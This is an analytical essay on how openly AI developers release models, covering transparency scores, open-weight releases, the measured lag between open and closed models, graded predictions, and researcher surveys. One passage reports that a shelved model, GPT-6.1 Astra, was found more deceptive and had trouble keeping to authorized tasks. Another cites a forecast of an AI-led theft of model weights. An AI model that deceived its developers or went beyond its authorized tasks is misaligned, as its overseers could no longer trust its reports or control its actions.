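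Other companies have become more secretive as well. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 AI companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about their main models, from training data to effects on society. The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. They disclosed more about tests of capability and risk, but often too little for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions.

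Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. Wan and colleagues revised their criteria and scored several companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI. In 2024 every company supplied its own report, often with information that was new to the public, while in 2025 the researchers had to gather the facts themselves for six of the 13 companies. But Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI all scored between 2 and 37 points lower than the year before, so the added companies don't account for the whole decline. There were also some clear reversals; AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

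Epoch AI's database of models shows the same change. It includes a figure for GPT-3's training compute, marked as reliable, but none for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 or Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Before 2023, the leading companies usually withheld a model's weights but explained how they had trained it. Now they usually withhold the training details too, and mainly publish test results and descriptions of risk.

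### Open weights from Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI

For several years, Meta was the largest company to publish the weights of its main language models. It offered the first Llama to approved researchers in February 2023, and copies leaked online within about a week. In July 2023 it let anyone download Llama 2, and most businesses could use it for free. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained the policy in a public letter a year later, writing that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models and did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system.

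DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 under a license that allows almost any use. It also published a paper on the training method but did not publish the training data. DeepSeek said it was sharing the model to support other researchers. That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that DeepSeek had reduced his company's lead. He also said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing its technology, according to Fortune (2025).

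On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. When the company announced its plans that spring, Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks told Fortune that open weights would let OpenAI reach customers who did not want to use ChatGPT or its API. He also thought value was moving from models to the products companies build around them, which would make a model less costly to give away.

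OpenAI did not release the weights of its best model. The larger gpt-oss model scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark results, while GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later without the weights, scores 150.0.

Meta made a similar choice on April 8, 2026, when it released Muse Spark without publishing its weights. Muse Spark scores 155.1 on the same index, one point below the version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had released a month earlier. Llama 2, whose weights Meta did publish, was much further behind, at 113.1 compared with 126.0 for the original GPT-4. Both companies have therefore published the weights of models that were well behind the best and withheld the weights of models close to the best, which are worth more to a competitor.

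Chinese companies have been more open with their leading models. DeepSeek and Moonshot published the weights of new models in April 2026, though Alibaba, which has released many open-weight models, kept the weights of Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus private. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, well below the 158.2 of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same week. So the Chinese companies have not yet had to decide whether to publish the weights of the world's leading model.

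The table compares what developers had published about several models once each release was complete.

| Model | Method details | Training code | Training data | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Yes | No | Small sample | Yes, in stages |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Yes | No | No | No |
| GPT-NeoX-20B (2022) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OPT-175B (2022) | Yes, with a logbook | Yes | Not as a finished set | On request |
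| BLOOM (2022) | Yes | Yes | Not as a finished set | Yes, with limits on use |
| GPT-4 (2023) | No | No | No | No |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Mostly | No | No | Yes, with limits on use |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Mostly | No | No | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | Partly | No | No | Yes |

Developers of open-weight models have released less alongside the weights since 2023 than they did in 2022, so users can run and adapt the models but can't rebuild them. Wan and colleagues found that DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30 out of 100 for transparency, slightly less than the mostly closed companies in the middle of the ranking. Two other developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81, which shows that a company can publish weights and also explain how it made them.

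### Restricted and delayed releases in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic allowed only selected organizations to use Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was so much better at hacking than earlier ones. Members of the access program, Project Glasswing, use the model to make their own software more secure. In June 2026 Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

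OpenAI had described a similar approach two years earlier, in its 2024 submission. It suggested that the developer of a dangerous model could warn the operators of critical infrastructure or limit access to the API, so that others had time to strengthen their defenses. It compared this to the way security researchers keep a newly found flaw secret until someone has fixed it.

On June 9, about two months after the restricted preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards send some requests to a weaker model instead. GPT-2's staged release took longer, nine months from the first stage to the last, but by the end anyone could download the model, whereas Anthropic still controls access to Fable 5.

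OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it, Reuters reported on September 28. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. Restricting the model to trusted customers would not solve this problem, because the concern was what it might do by itself. With GPT-2 and Mythos Preview, the developers had mainly feared misuse by people. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

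On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a broader pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company will not generally release new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Customers can still use existing models, including Claude Fable 5.2, which came out earlier that month. Anthropic can still use new models internally, but it will wait 14 days before using each one for research on making AI more capable. As of December 5, nobody could say how long the pause would last.

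Outsiders can check only some of the evidence behind these decisions. The companies ran most of the tests themselves, and a delay can have commercial as well as safety reasons. Still, a company loses sales by holding back a finished model, so the safety explanation is more believable than it would be if the delay saved money.

### Measuring the open-closed lag

The lag between a closed model and an equally good open one depends on what counts as "open" and "equally good". Cottier measured it only for GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020. Meta published OPT-175B 23 months later. OPT's accuracy was about 2% worse on average over 14 benchmarks, which was the largest gap Cottier allowed for an "equally good" model. He calls that threshold somewhat arbitrary. Meta also had to approve each request for OPT's weights. In mid-November 2022, more than 29 months after GPT-3, Rethink Priorities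 was 90% confident that nobody had released a clearly better model for anyone to download.

Epoch AI measures an average lag. For its latest estimate, it repeated three steps for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026.

1. Find the open-weight model with the highest index score among those available that day.
2. Find the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that open-weight model.
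3. Count the days between the two dates.

The average of these counts was about four months. The index scores are estimates, so Epoch AI measures how much they could vary by drawing many random samples from its benchmark results and recalculating every model's score for each sample. If the open model beats the closed one in at least 5% of the samples, the closed model is no longer considered "significantly better" and the open model counts as having caught up. This rule is generous, since the open model can be behind in 95% of the samples and still pass.

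The choice of rule affects the measured lag. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, and it scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, scored 153.5. By these scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the two models' uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so the rule might treat them as equal and give a shorter lag. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

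| Measure | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to OPT-175B | 2020 to 2022 | 23 months |
| GPT-3 to a clearly better model anyone could download | 2020 to 2022 | more than 29 months |
| Epoch AI's average, published in October 2025 | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's average | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| The same, if the open model must score higher | January to May 2026 | 6 months |

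The fall from 23 months to three is partly due to a change of method. Cottier followed only GPT-3, which was unusually far ahead. He estimates that it arrived 11 months earlier than the field would have expected. An average over many days also includes periods when the best closed model was only slightly better than the one before, so it can hide long waits after a big jump. For example, thirteen months after GPT-4's release, the French company Mistral's open-weight Mixtral 8x22B still scored almost five points below it. But even the strictest figure for 2026 is about a quarter of Cottier's 23 months, so the lag has probably become much shorter since GPT-3.

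The later rise from three months to four is much weaker evidence of a change. The three-month figure covers almost three years, but the four-month figure covers only five months, so one or two releases could account for the rise. The gap in scores over those five months averaged 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), about the same as the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI gives two reasons its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. The index also leaves out any model without enough public results, and the leading companies don't always release their best models. For example, an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind appears in the database without a score.

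Missing scores can also make the lag look too long. DeepSeek published the weights of V4-Pro on April 24, 2026, but the database has no index score for it either. If V4-Pro was better than Kimi K2.6, then for the last five weeks of the period the best open-weight model was stronger than the index showed.

Unreleased models are probably the larger problem. DeepMind finished Gopher, which was better than GPT-3, in December 2020 but did not publish a paper about it until a year later. During that year, anyone comparing public models would have thought GPT-3 was still the best. If a company today finishes a model three months before releasing it, an open-weight model four months behind the public frontier is seven months behind the company's newest model.

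Anthropic's pause could make the index more misleading. If leading companies stop releasing new models while others continue to publish weights, open-weight models will catch up with the best public ones and the measured lag will shrink, even if the companies' private lead is growing.

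## Predictions about release and how they turned out

Predictions about whether developers would publish their models are rarer than predictions about what the models would do, and few include a probability. The earliest are from 2018, before anyone had built a language model capable enough for its release to be controversial.

### Two predictions from 2018

In early 2018 OpenAI still published most of its research. But in its Charter, a statement of principles from that spring, it wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its "traditional publishing in the future". It also expected that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Clark (2018) included the Charter in testimony to the US House of Representatives on April 18. That year OpenAI also removed a line about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities" from its mission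 statement, according to Willison, who compared successive versions.

About ten months after publishing its Charter, OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2, and in 2023 it stopped disclosing how it trained its main models. Its expectation that it would publish less was correct, but OpenAI was predicting its own decisions, so the Charter was closer to an announcement than a forecast. Safety, the reason it gave, explains the 2023 change less well. When GPT-4 came out, Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for keeping the details secret, according to Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*.

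The other early prediction came from outside the company, in the State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich and his colleagues. Each year they make up to ten predictions for the next twelve months, then grade them in the following edition. In 2018 they predicted that a major research institution would "go dark" by not publishing key work because of geopolitical concerns. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists this as a hit, citing GPT-2 and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small AI safety nonprofit that had decided to keep new research private by default.

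Neither case fits the prediction's wording. OpenAI held GPT-2 back because it feared misuse, not because of rivalry between countries, and it eventually published the full model. The institute's main worry was that its results might speed up the development of dangerous AI. State of AI Report (2026) grades a prediction as "partial" when it gets the direction right but fails a specific condition, and that seems the fairer grade here.

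### Cottier's predictions of late 2022

Ben Cottier's study of how GPT-3-like models spread ended with the most detailed predictions about release made before ChatGPT's effects were clear. He expected the leading developers to publish less as their models improved, because they would want to keep their lead, protect valuable technology, avoid regulators' attention and prevent misuse. He thought these reasons would usually outweigh the benefits of publishing, such as a better reputation and the chance to learn from other people's improvements.

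He also expected other groups to keep reacting to this secrecy by building open alternatives, as EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience had just done. He thought this would continue for five years only if two conditions held. Some capable developer had to want to spread its models, which he gave a 70% chance. There also had to be enough people frustrated by their lack of access that they could persuade such a developer to help them, which he gave an 80% chance. If the 80% assumes that the first condition holds, the chance of both is 0.70 × 0.80 = 56%.

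| Prediction | Probability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In every year from 2023 until transformative AI, the top three developers are more closed on average than in 2022 | 70% | True so far |
| Google publishes fewer of its best language models than before | 65% | True |
| For five years, at least one developer that wants to spread its models can match the best results within a year | 70% | Probably on course; undecided until late 2027 |
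| For five years, groups without access create enough demand for open models | 80% | On course, but hard to grade |
| After five years, this kind of open release is much reduced | more than 50% | Undecided until at least late 2027 |

Cottier's top three were Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, but he said the prediction applied to whichever companies led at the time. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the leaders. All three scored lower for transparency in 2025 than in 2024, and all now withhold training details that developers routinely published in 2022. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are an exception, but they don't reverse the average trend because OpenAI kept its best model closed.

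But the grade depends on what "closed" means. In 2022 Google had not released PaLM, then its largest language model, whereas anyone can now use Gemini 4. Cottier was interested in whether methods, code, data and weights were published, so wider access to a hosted model doesn't count against his prediction. A correct prediction about public access to Google's best models would have been nearly the opposite of his.

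He considered Google's mixed record. The company had published the weights of T5 in 2019 and Switch Transformer in 2021, but not those of LaMDA or PaLM in 2022. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that Google withheld models mainly because of ethical concerns and that her managers were sincerely worried. Google has since published the weights of smaller models under the name Gemma, but not those of its leading Gemini models. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic generally keep their most advanced models closed.

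That makes the prediction correct if the comparison is with 2019 to 2022 as a whole. If it is with 2022 alone, the number of Google's best models being published couldn't fall, because it was already zero. Cottier was partly extending an existing trend.

The prediction that some open developer would stay within a year of the best models seems to hold on recent evidence. Epoch AI put the average lag for early 2026 at four months, or six by its stricter rule. Open developers may have missed the one-year limit at least once, in 2024, when Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B was still behind GPT-4 thirteen months after GPT-4's release. That would count against the prediction if "keeps up" means always staying within a year, but not if it means usually doing so.

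Cottier named Meta as a company likely to catch up with the leaders, but Chinese companies have done much of the catching up. He also expected the leaders to stay more than two years ahead of "other actors". That was far too long if the term includes companies such as DeepSeek, but he may have meant universities and small groups.

He said open release might decline after five years if the leaders got so far ahead that nobody could replicate their models, or if the developers willing to publish decided it had become too dangerous. Neither had happened by December 2026. Anthropic's restrictions on its newest models are little evidence that the second is happening, because Anthropic never published its best models. A lasting policy change at Moonshot or DeepSeek would be much stronger evidence.

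### What two correct predictions are worth

Only the first two predictions are settled enough to score, and the first only for the years so far. Their Brier scores are

(0.70 − 1)² = 0.09

(0.65 − 1)² ≈ 0.12

The average is about 0.11, much better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But if Google had chosen the opposite policy, the second score would have been 0.65² ≈ 0.42 and the average about 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%.

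The two predictions are also closely linked, since Google is one of the top three developers. Someone who tossed a coin to guess each direction would get both right a quarter of the time. If the two outcomes always went together, a person using one toss for both would be right half the time.

Counting the next two predictions as hits would improve the average score to about 0.09 but wouldn't add much independent evidence, because all four depend on language models becoming valuable. That value gave the leaders a reason to keep their models private, and competitors and customers a reason to want open ones. Cottier's reasoning about these incentives has held up well, which may be better evidence of his judgment than the score.

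### The State of AI Report's calls on open models

In 2024 Benaich's team predicted that an open-source alternative to OpenAI's o1 would surpass it "across a range of reasoning benchmarks". DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the State of AI Report scorecard counts the prediction as correct because R1 beat o1 on two math tests and on SWE-bench Verified. Three tests are a narrow range, and R1 was open source only in the loose sense, but the main point was right and came true within months.

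This prediction was about whether an open model would catch up with o1. OpenAI had announced o3 before R1 appeared, so an open model could surpass o1 without matching the best closed model.

The October 2025 prediction is harder to grade. It was that a "major AI lab" would return to open-sourcing "frontier models" to win over the current US administration. A year later, the team judged it correct. They cited two models whose weights the AI company Poolside had released, the chipmaker NVIDIA's release of Nemotron 3 Ultra, and the startup Reflection AI's commitment to open weights. They also cited major labs' support for the campaign for American open-weight models.

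State of AI Report's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* explained what would count before the team graded the prediction. In the strong version, a major frontier lab would release, or commit to release, a frontier or near-frontier model and explicitly justify this in terms of US competitiveness, policy access or national strategy. The team ruled out gpt-oss because it came before the prediction and was a tier below the best models.

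The scorecard's examples don't meet that test. Benaich's own 2026 report describes the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and none of the three is among the examples. "Leans back" also implies that a company had moved away from openness, but Reflection was already calling itself America's open frontier lab when it raised $2 billion in October 2025, shortly before the prediction appeared.

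Meta is a much better example, though the scorecard's explanation doesn't mention it. The company withheld the weights of Muse Spark in April 2026, but said in August that it would publish those of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Nolan reports that Mark Zuckerberg presented this as an answer to Chinese open models and asked Washington to remove obstacles for American ones. Meta published the weights on October 15, about a week after the grade came out, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*.

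Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that Meta by then had stronger models, called Muse Wonder, which it kept on its own services. In Meta's own results, the open model scored 76.4 on a coding test, compared with 85 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, but it did better on a test of choosing and using tools.

Meta's August commitment could make the prediction correct under the "near-frontier" test, but the original prediction was about "frontier models". Meta's motive is also uncertain. Zuckerberg clearly wanted help from the administration, but Nolan suggests that Meta may also have wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short, and needed to reassure investors. It would therefore be safer to grade the prediction as partly correct.

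Regrading the 2018 and 2025 predictions from hits to partials would barely change the overall record. The team counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among 69 predictions, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partials. Regrading would lower these rates to 45% and 56%. It would have a much larger effect on the three predictions about openness, which would go from three hits to one hit and two partials.

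The State of AI Report team grades its own predictions, and for that reason the report advises readers to be suspicious of those marked partially correct. Predictions marked correct need the same scrutiny, which prediction markets can't always provide. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* describes markets on the 2025 predictions in which the team's own grades determine the payouts. Traders in these markets have to predict the grade, which may differ from what happened.

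### What company leaders predicted and did

In 2023, Sutskever gave competition as the main reason for secrecy. He thought safety would become a more important reason as models became capable of greater harm. He also predicted that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise".

The first forecast has failed so far. OpenAI itself published the gpt-oss weights in August 2025. A year later, Microsoft (2026) hosted an open letter calling for a strong American ecosystem of open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a comparison of safety practices across developers and countries, found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced models openly. "Everyone" was always unlikely to agree, and "a few years" has no exact end, but opinion was still widely divided in late 2026.

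He would have done better to predict that the leading companies would keep their strongest models closed. They have more or less done so, and he already had reason to expect it in 2023.

Sutskever's forecast about safety has more support. In 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, both for safety reasons. But those decisions were about who could use a model, while Sutskever was explaining why OpenAI wouldn't describe how it had built one. Competition still limits that kind of disclosure. Anthropic, for example, cut commercially sensitive details from METR's report.

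In his July 2024 public letter supporting open release, Zuckerberg said he expected Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry from 2025. They didn't, and in April 2026 Meta replaced them at the top of its range with Muse Spark, its first AI model without open weights, as The Decoder noted.

Zuckerberg had signaled that change nine months earlier, in July 2025, when he wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, Nolan (2025) took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases. That interpretation fit Meta's next release but not the one in October 2026, when the company published a version of Muse Spark with extra safety training for use outside its own services.

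Taken literally, the 2025 statement is consistent with both decisions, because a company that is "careful" may publish one model and withhold another. It is therefore nearly impossible to prove wrong. Leaders know their own plans, so their statements can help predict the next few months. But Meta's policy changed direction twice in little more than two years, with Zuckerberg in charge throughout.

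### The forecasts OpenAI commissioned for GPT-4

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked forecasters how the way it released the model would affect the rest of the industry. The company was concerned about "acceleration risk", the risk that competition would lower safety standards, spread bad practices and bring advanced AI sooner. It chose the forecasters for their record in forecasting competitions rather than for their knowledge of AI.

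The forecasters considered how changes to the timing, publicity and commercial terms of GPT-4's release would affect specific indicators of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety research and testing, partly because it was concerned about acceleration. It released GPT-4 in March 2023 without the further delay.

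OpenAI was skeptical about the second suggestion. It had learned from recent launches that keeping quiet may achieve little when a model offers new abilities that people can easily try. It didn't name those launches, but ChatGPT fits the description, since it had become famous even though the company introduced it as a research preview less than four months earlier.

Nobody can score these forecasts properly. If *A* is the amount of acceleration, the forecasters were comparing two quantities:

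E[*A* | release in March 2023] and E[*A* | release six months later]

Only the first release happened, so readers cannot check the forecast for the second. The section on acceleration also gives no probabilities or effect sizes. If OpenAI had published the forecasters' figures for the release it chose, such as the number of comparable models they expected within a year, readers could have checked that half of the comparison.

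OpenAI predicted in a separate analysis that GPT-4 would most likely affect other countries by increasing demand there for competing products. Chinese companies have since become leading suppliers of open-weight models, which is consistent with that prediction, but their government and customers might have wanted such products even if OpenAI had waited to release GPT-4.

### When open models would draw level

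In mid-2026 a chart of the lag between open and closed models circulated on Twitter. It used the Intelligence Index, a combined score published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and showed the lag shrinking since about the summer of 2024. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, extended the trend with a straight line, which reached zero around December 3, 2026.

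When that date passed, closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still ahead, as Dborin had expected. He had repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag was almost flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other benchmarks it had grown somewhat.

If open models were five months behind in June, they matched the closed models of January. To follow the straight line and catch up by December, they would have to make eleven months of closed-model progress in six months. Unless they then slowed down abruptly, the same line would put them ahead by a steadily growing margin. A lag can keep shrinking for a while, but that is no reason to expect developers who learn partly by following the leaders to pass them on schedule.

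In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert argued that closed American models would clearly pull ahead of open ones. He was surprised that they hadn't already, given how much more computing power their developers had. One reason for his forecast is that companies increasingly improve models by training them on tasks like their customers'. A company whose customers use its own coding agent can see where the agent fails and may be able to train on that feedback, while the developer of a downloaded model sees much less of it.

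Lambert also expected Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding problems, perhaps before the end of 2026. He expected these to affect their models three to nine months later, which would be between March and September 2027 if the problems began in December 2026. He thought American open models would slowly regain users from early 2027, and that calls to ban some open models would continue but bans would be impossible to enforce. He gave no probabilities and no threshold for "clearly draw ahead". Epoch AI's measured lag would be a reasonable test, if unreleased models don't distort it.

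FutureSearch (2026) gives a 13% chance that an open-weight model will be alone at the top of a major combined leaderboard for at least 91 days in total during 2027, with tied days counting half. The chance that one reaches the top at all, even briefly, is about 35% to 45%. This implies a 29% to 37% chance that an open model that reaches first place will hold it long enough. A typical leader lasts only about seven weeks.

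When FutureSearch made the forecast in mid-2026, the best open-weight model scored 51 on the Intelligence Index and Claude Fable 5 scored 60. On LMArena, where people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them, the best clearly open model ranked about 27th. That sounds far behind, but the gap was only 36 points on the Elo scale, which converts ratings into expected wins. The stronger model's chance of winning a comparison is

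1 / (1 + 10^(−36/400)) ≈ 55%

People would therefore have preferred the open model's answer about 45% of the time. The lag can also look longer on tests that developers have had less chance to practice on. FutureSearch cites a US government evaluation that put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, twice Epoch AI's average lag.

Two later events could raise the chance that an open model briefly takes the lead. The forecast treated Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed as a sign that Western companies were protecting their best models, but Meta has since published a version of it. Anthropic, which led the Intelligence Index in October, has also paused general release of new frontier models. An open model is most likely to reach first place during such a gap in closed releases. OpenAI and Google can still fill the gap, so the 13% for a lasting lead needs less adjustment than the 35% to 45%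 for a short one.

One of Benaich's nine predictions for 2027 is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model from a leading lab. If the thieves posted the weights online, the lag between open and closed models could immediately fall to zero. None of the nine predictions is about a developer choosing to publish a model.

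## What researchers say developers should release

There is much less evidence about what researchers think developers should release than about what they expect developers to release. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants clearly said how they expected companies to use models that can do AI research. Half expected companies to keep these models internal, and 20% expected public deployment. Those who expected internal use were more likely to worry about oversight and a lack of outside scrutiny. One participant called internal-only deployment "a big risk factor, because there's just less information".

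### Machine learning researchers in 2019

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers about when human-level AI would arrive. They also asked about ethics and governance, and published those answers separately in 2021. The 524 respondents had published at leading machine learning conferences, and a strong majority agreed that research institutions should review work for potential harms before publishing it.

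Respondents more strongly supported always sharing a project's results and a description of its methods than always sharing its code, training data or trained model.

Neither answer shows that these researchers wanted to restrict powerful models. A reviewer who looks for harms may approve nearly everything, and researchers often keep data or code private because of privacy rules, commercial contracts or the work needed to tidy it up. OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages that year, and most trained models in conference papers were far too limited for anyone to worry about releasing them.

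### Safety and governance experts in 2023

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked a more direct question in spring 2023, a few weeks after GPT-4's release. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, they invited 92 people they considered leading experts on the safety and governance of advanced AI, and 51 replied. About half worked at "AGI labs", the researchers' term for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence or do similar research, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. The rest came mainly from universities, think tanks and nonprofits.

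Respondents rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). One statement was that AGI labs "should not open-source powerful models" unless they "can demonstrate that it is ...". Of the 51 respondents, 29 strongly agreed, 14 somewhat agreed, one was neutral, six somewhat disagreed and one strongly disagreed.

| What AGI labs should do | Agree | Disagree | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
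| Review research for potential harms before publishing it | 98% | 2% | 1.69 |
| Deploy powerful models in stages | 92% | 4% | 1.33 |
| Not open-source powerful models unless shown to be safe | 84% | 14% | 1.25 |
| Give independent researchers API access to deployed models | 84% | 6% | 1.22 |
| Strongly consider deploying powerful models only through an API | 76% | 8% | 1.19 |
| Not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones | 57% | 16% | 0.64 |

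The 84% is typical of the survey, in which the average statement got 85% agreement. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the statements' abstract wording made them easy to agree with. But open-sourcing was among the more divisive subjects, with three times the average disagreement for all 50 statements and no "I don't know" answers.

Someone who thinks almost every model is safe to publish could agree with the statement, and so could someone who thinks no powerful model ever will be. It puts the burden of proof on the developer but doesn't define "powerful", "sufficiently safe" or what would count as a demonstration. The researchers first labeled it "no open-sourcing", then changed the label to "no unsafe open-sourcing" to prevent misunderstanding. They didn't ask respondents for their reasons, or whether the practice should apply immediately or only as AGI approached.

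The survey did not find that lab employees favored restrictions more than others did, even though several of the labs benefit commercially from closed models. The average rating was 1.24 among lab employees, 1.36 among academics and 1.27 among people in civil society, and the differences were not statistically significant. The groups were small enough that the survey could have missed a moderate difference.

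Non-response may also have affected the result. Support among all 92 people invited would have been 47% (43 / 92) if the 41 who didn't reply had all disagreed with the statement, and 91% (84 / 92) if they had all agreed. Those are extreme cases, and a 55% response rate is high for such a survey. The choice of whom to invite probably affected the result more. Schuett and colleagues concede that their list leaned toward people they knew and toward specialists in AGI safety and governance.

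### Why the two surveys don't show a trend

A strong majority supported review before publication in the 2019 survey, and 98% did in the 2023 survey, but the two surveys sampled very different people. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published technical papers, whatever their views on risk. The 2023 sample consisted largely of people who worked on reducing risks from advanced AI, so support could look higher in 2023 even if nobody had changed their mind.

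The questions also differed, with those in 2019 covering machine learning research in general and those in 2023 covering a few companies and their most powerful models. A researcher could have told Zhang and colleagues in 2019 that trained models should always be shared and still have agreed in 2023 that OpenAI should not publish GPT-4 without evidence that doing so was safe.

### Surveys since 2024

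Larger surveys of researchers have since covered AI's risks, but release has not been prominent in them. In summer 2024 a team at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers, about eight times as many as Zhang and colleagues did. The team's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists no main finding about whether developers should publish their models.

The same team later analyzed answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). Of the respondents, 10.6% named malicious use and 3.9% named the concentration of power. One respondent in the second group feared that AI "centralizes power in the hands of a few corporate actors".

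These are two of the main worries in the debate over open weights, but the percentages don't show how many respondents support or oppose open release. Each person was asked for only one worry, and most named something else, such as misinformation or jobs. People who fear malicious use may also think that open models help defenders. The response rate was under 8%, so the sample may not represent the field.

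For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 303 experts to rate 27 ways of reducing large-scale risks, and 76 completed the survey. One measure was to deploy powerful models in stages, with gradually wider API access, and to require this before any open-source release. The researchers did not include it among their eight priority measures, though they did include outside audits and risk assessments before deployment. In written comments, some experts suggested restricting open models above certain risk thresholds.

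Those ratings measure how effective experts think such a rule would be, and Uuk and colleagues warn that this is not the same as supporting its adoption. Respondents also had to assume that the law required each measure and that a competent regulator oversaw it. The staged-release item combined gradual API access with limits on open-sourcing, so its ratings don't show what experts thought of each policy separately. Only 8% of this sample worked in industry, so the results aren't comparable with those of the 2023 survey.

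No known survey series has repeated the same question about open weights with comparable groups of researchers. Forecasts of human-level AI clearly changed after 2022, but existing surveys can't show whether researchers' views on release also changed.

### Reasons on each side

Open letters and policy reports give reasons, which the surveys mostly lack, but they can't show how many researchers accept those reasons. In July 2026, 32 technology companies and industry organizations published the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which asked American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). The letter soon had nearly 150 signatories, as Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* reported.

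The signatories were organizations, and many had a commercial interest. Nvidia, for example, benefits if many small developers need chips. Signing did not commit a company to publishing its best model, and OpenAI and Google both signed while keeping theirs closed.

Much of the letter is about access and control. In the full text, reproduced in IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026), the signatories say that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without paying to train one. They say open weights also let users keep control of their data and avoid depending on a single supplier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that without open weights, communities in poorer regions could miss out on AI's benefits, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

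Supporters also want to stop a few companies from controlling the technology. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change considers this the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. The letter's signatories warn that relying on a few closed models could create single points of failure.

Outside scrutiny is another common reason for publishing weights. When anyone can download a model, many more people can test it, find flaws and develop safeguards. This is a strong argument against complete secrecy but a weaker one for publishing weights, because a developer can give outside researchers special access instead. Most of the 2023 experts supported API access for independent researchers, and one measure in the survey by Uuk and colleagues would let vetted outsiders inspect a model's internals.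 But the developer chooses who gets this access, whereas anyone can study published weights without permission.

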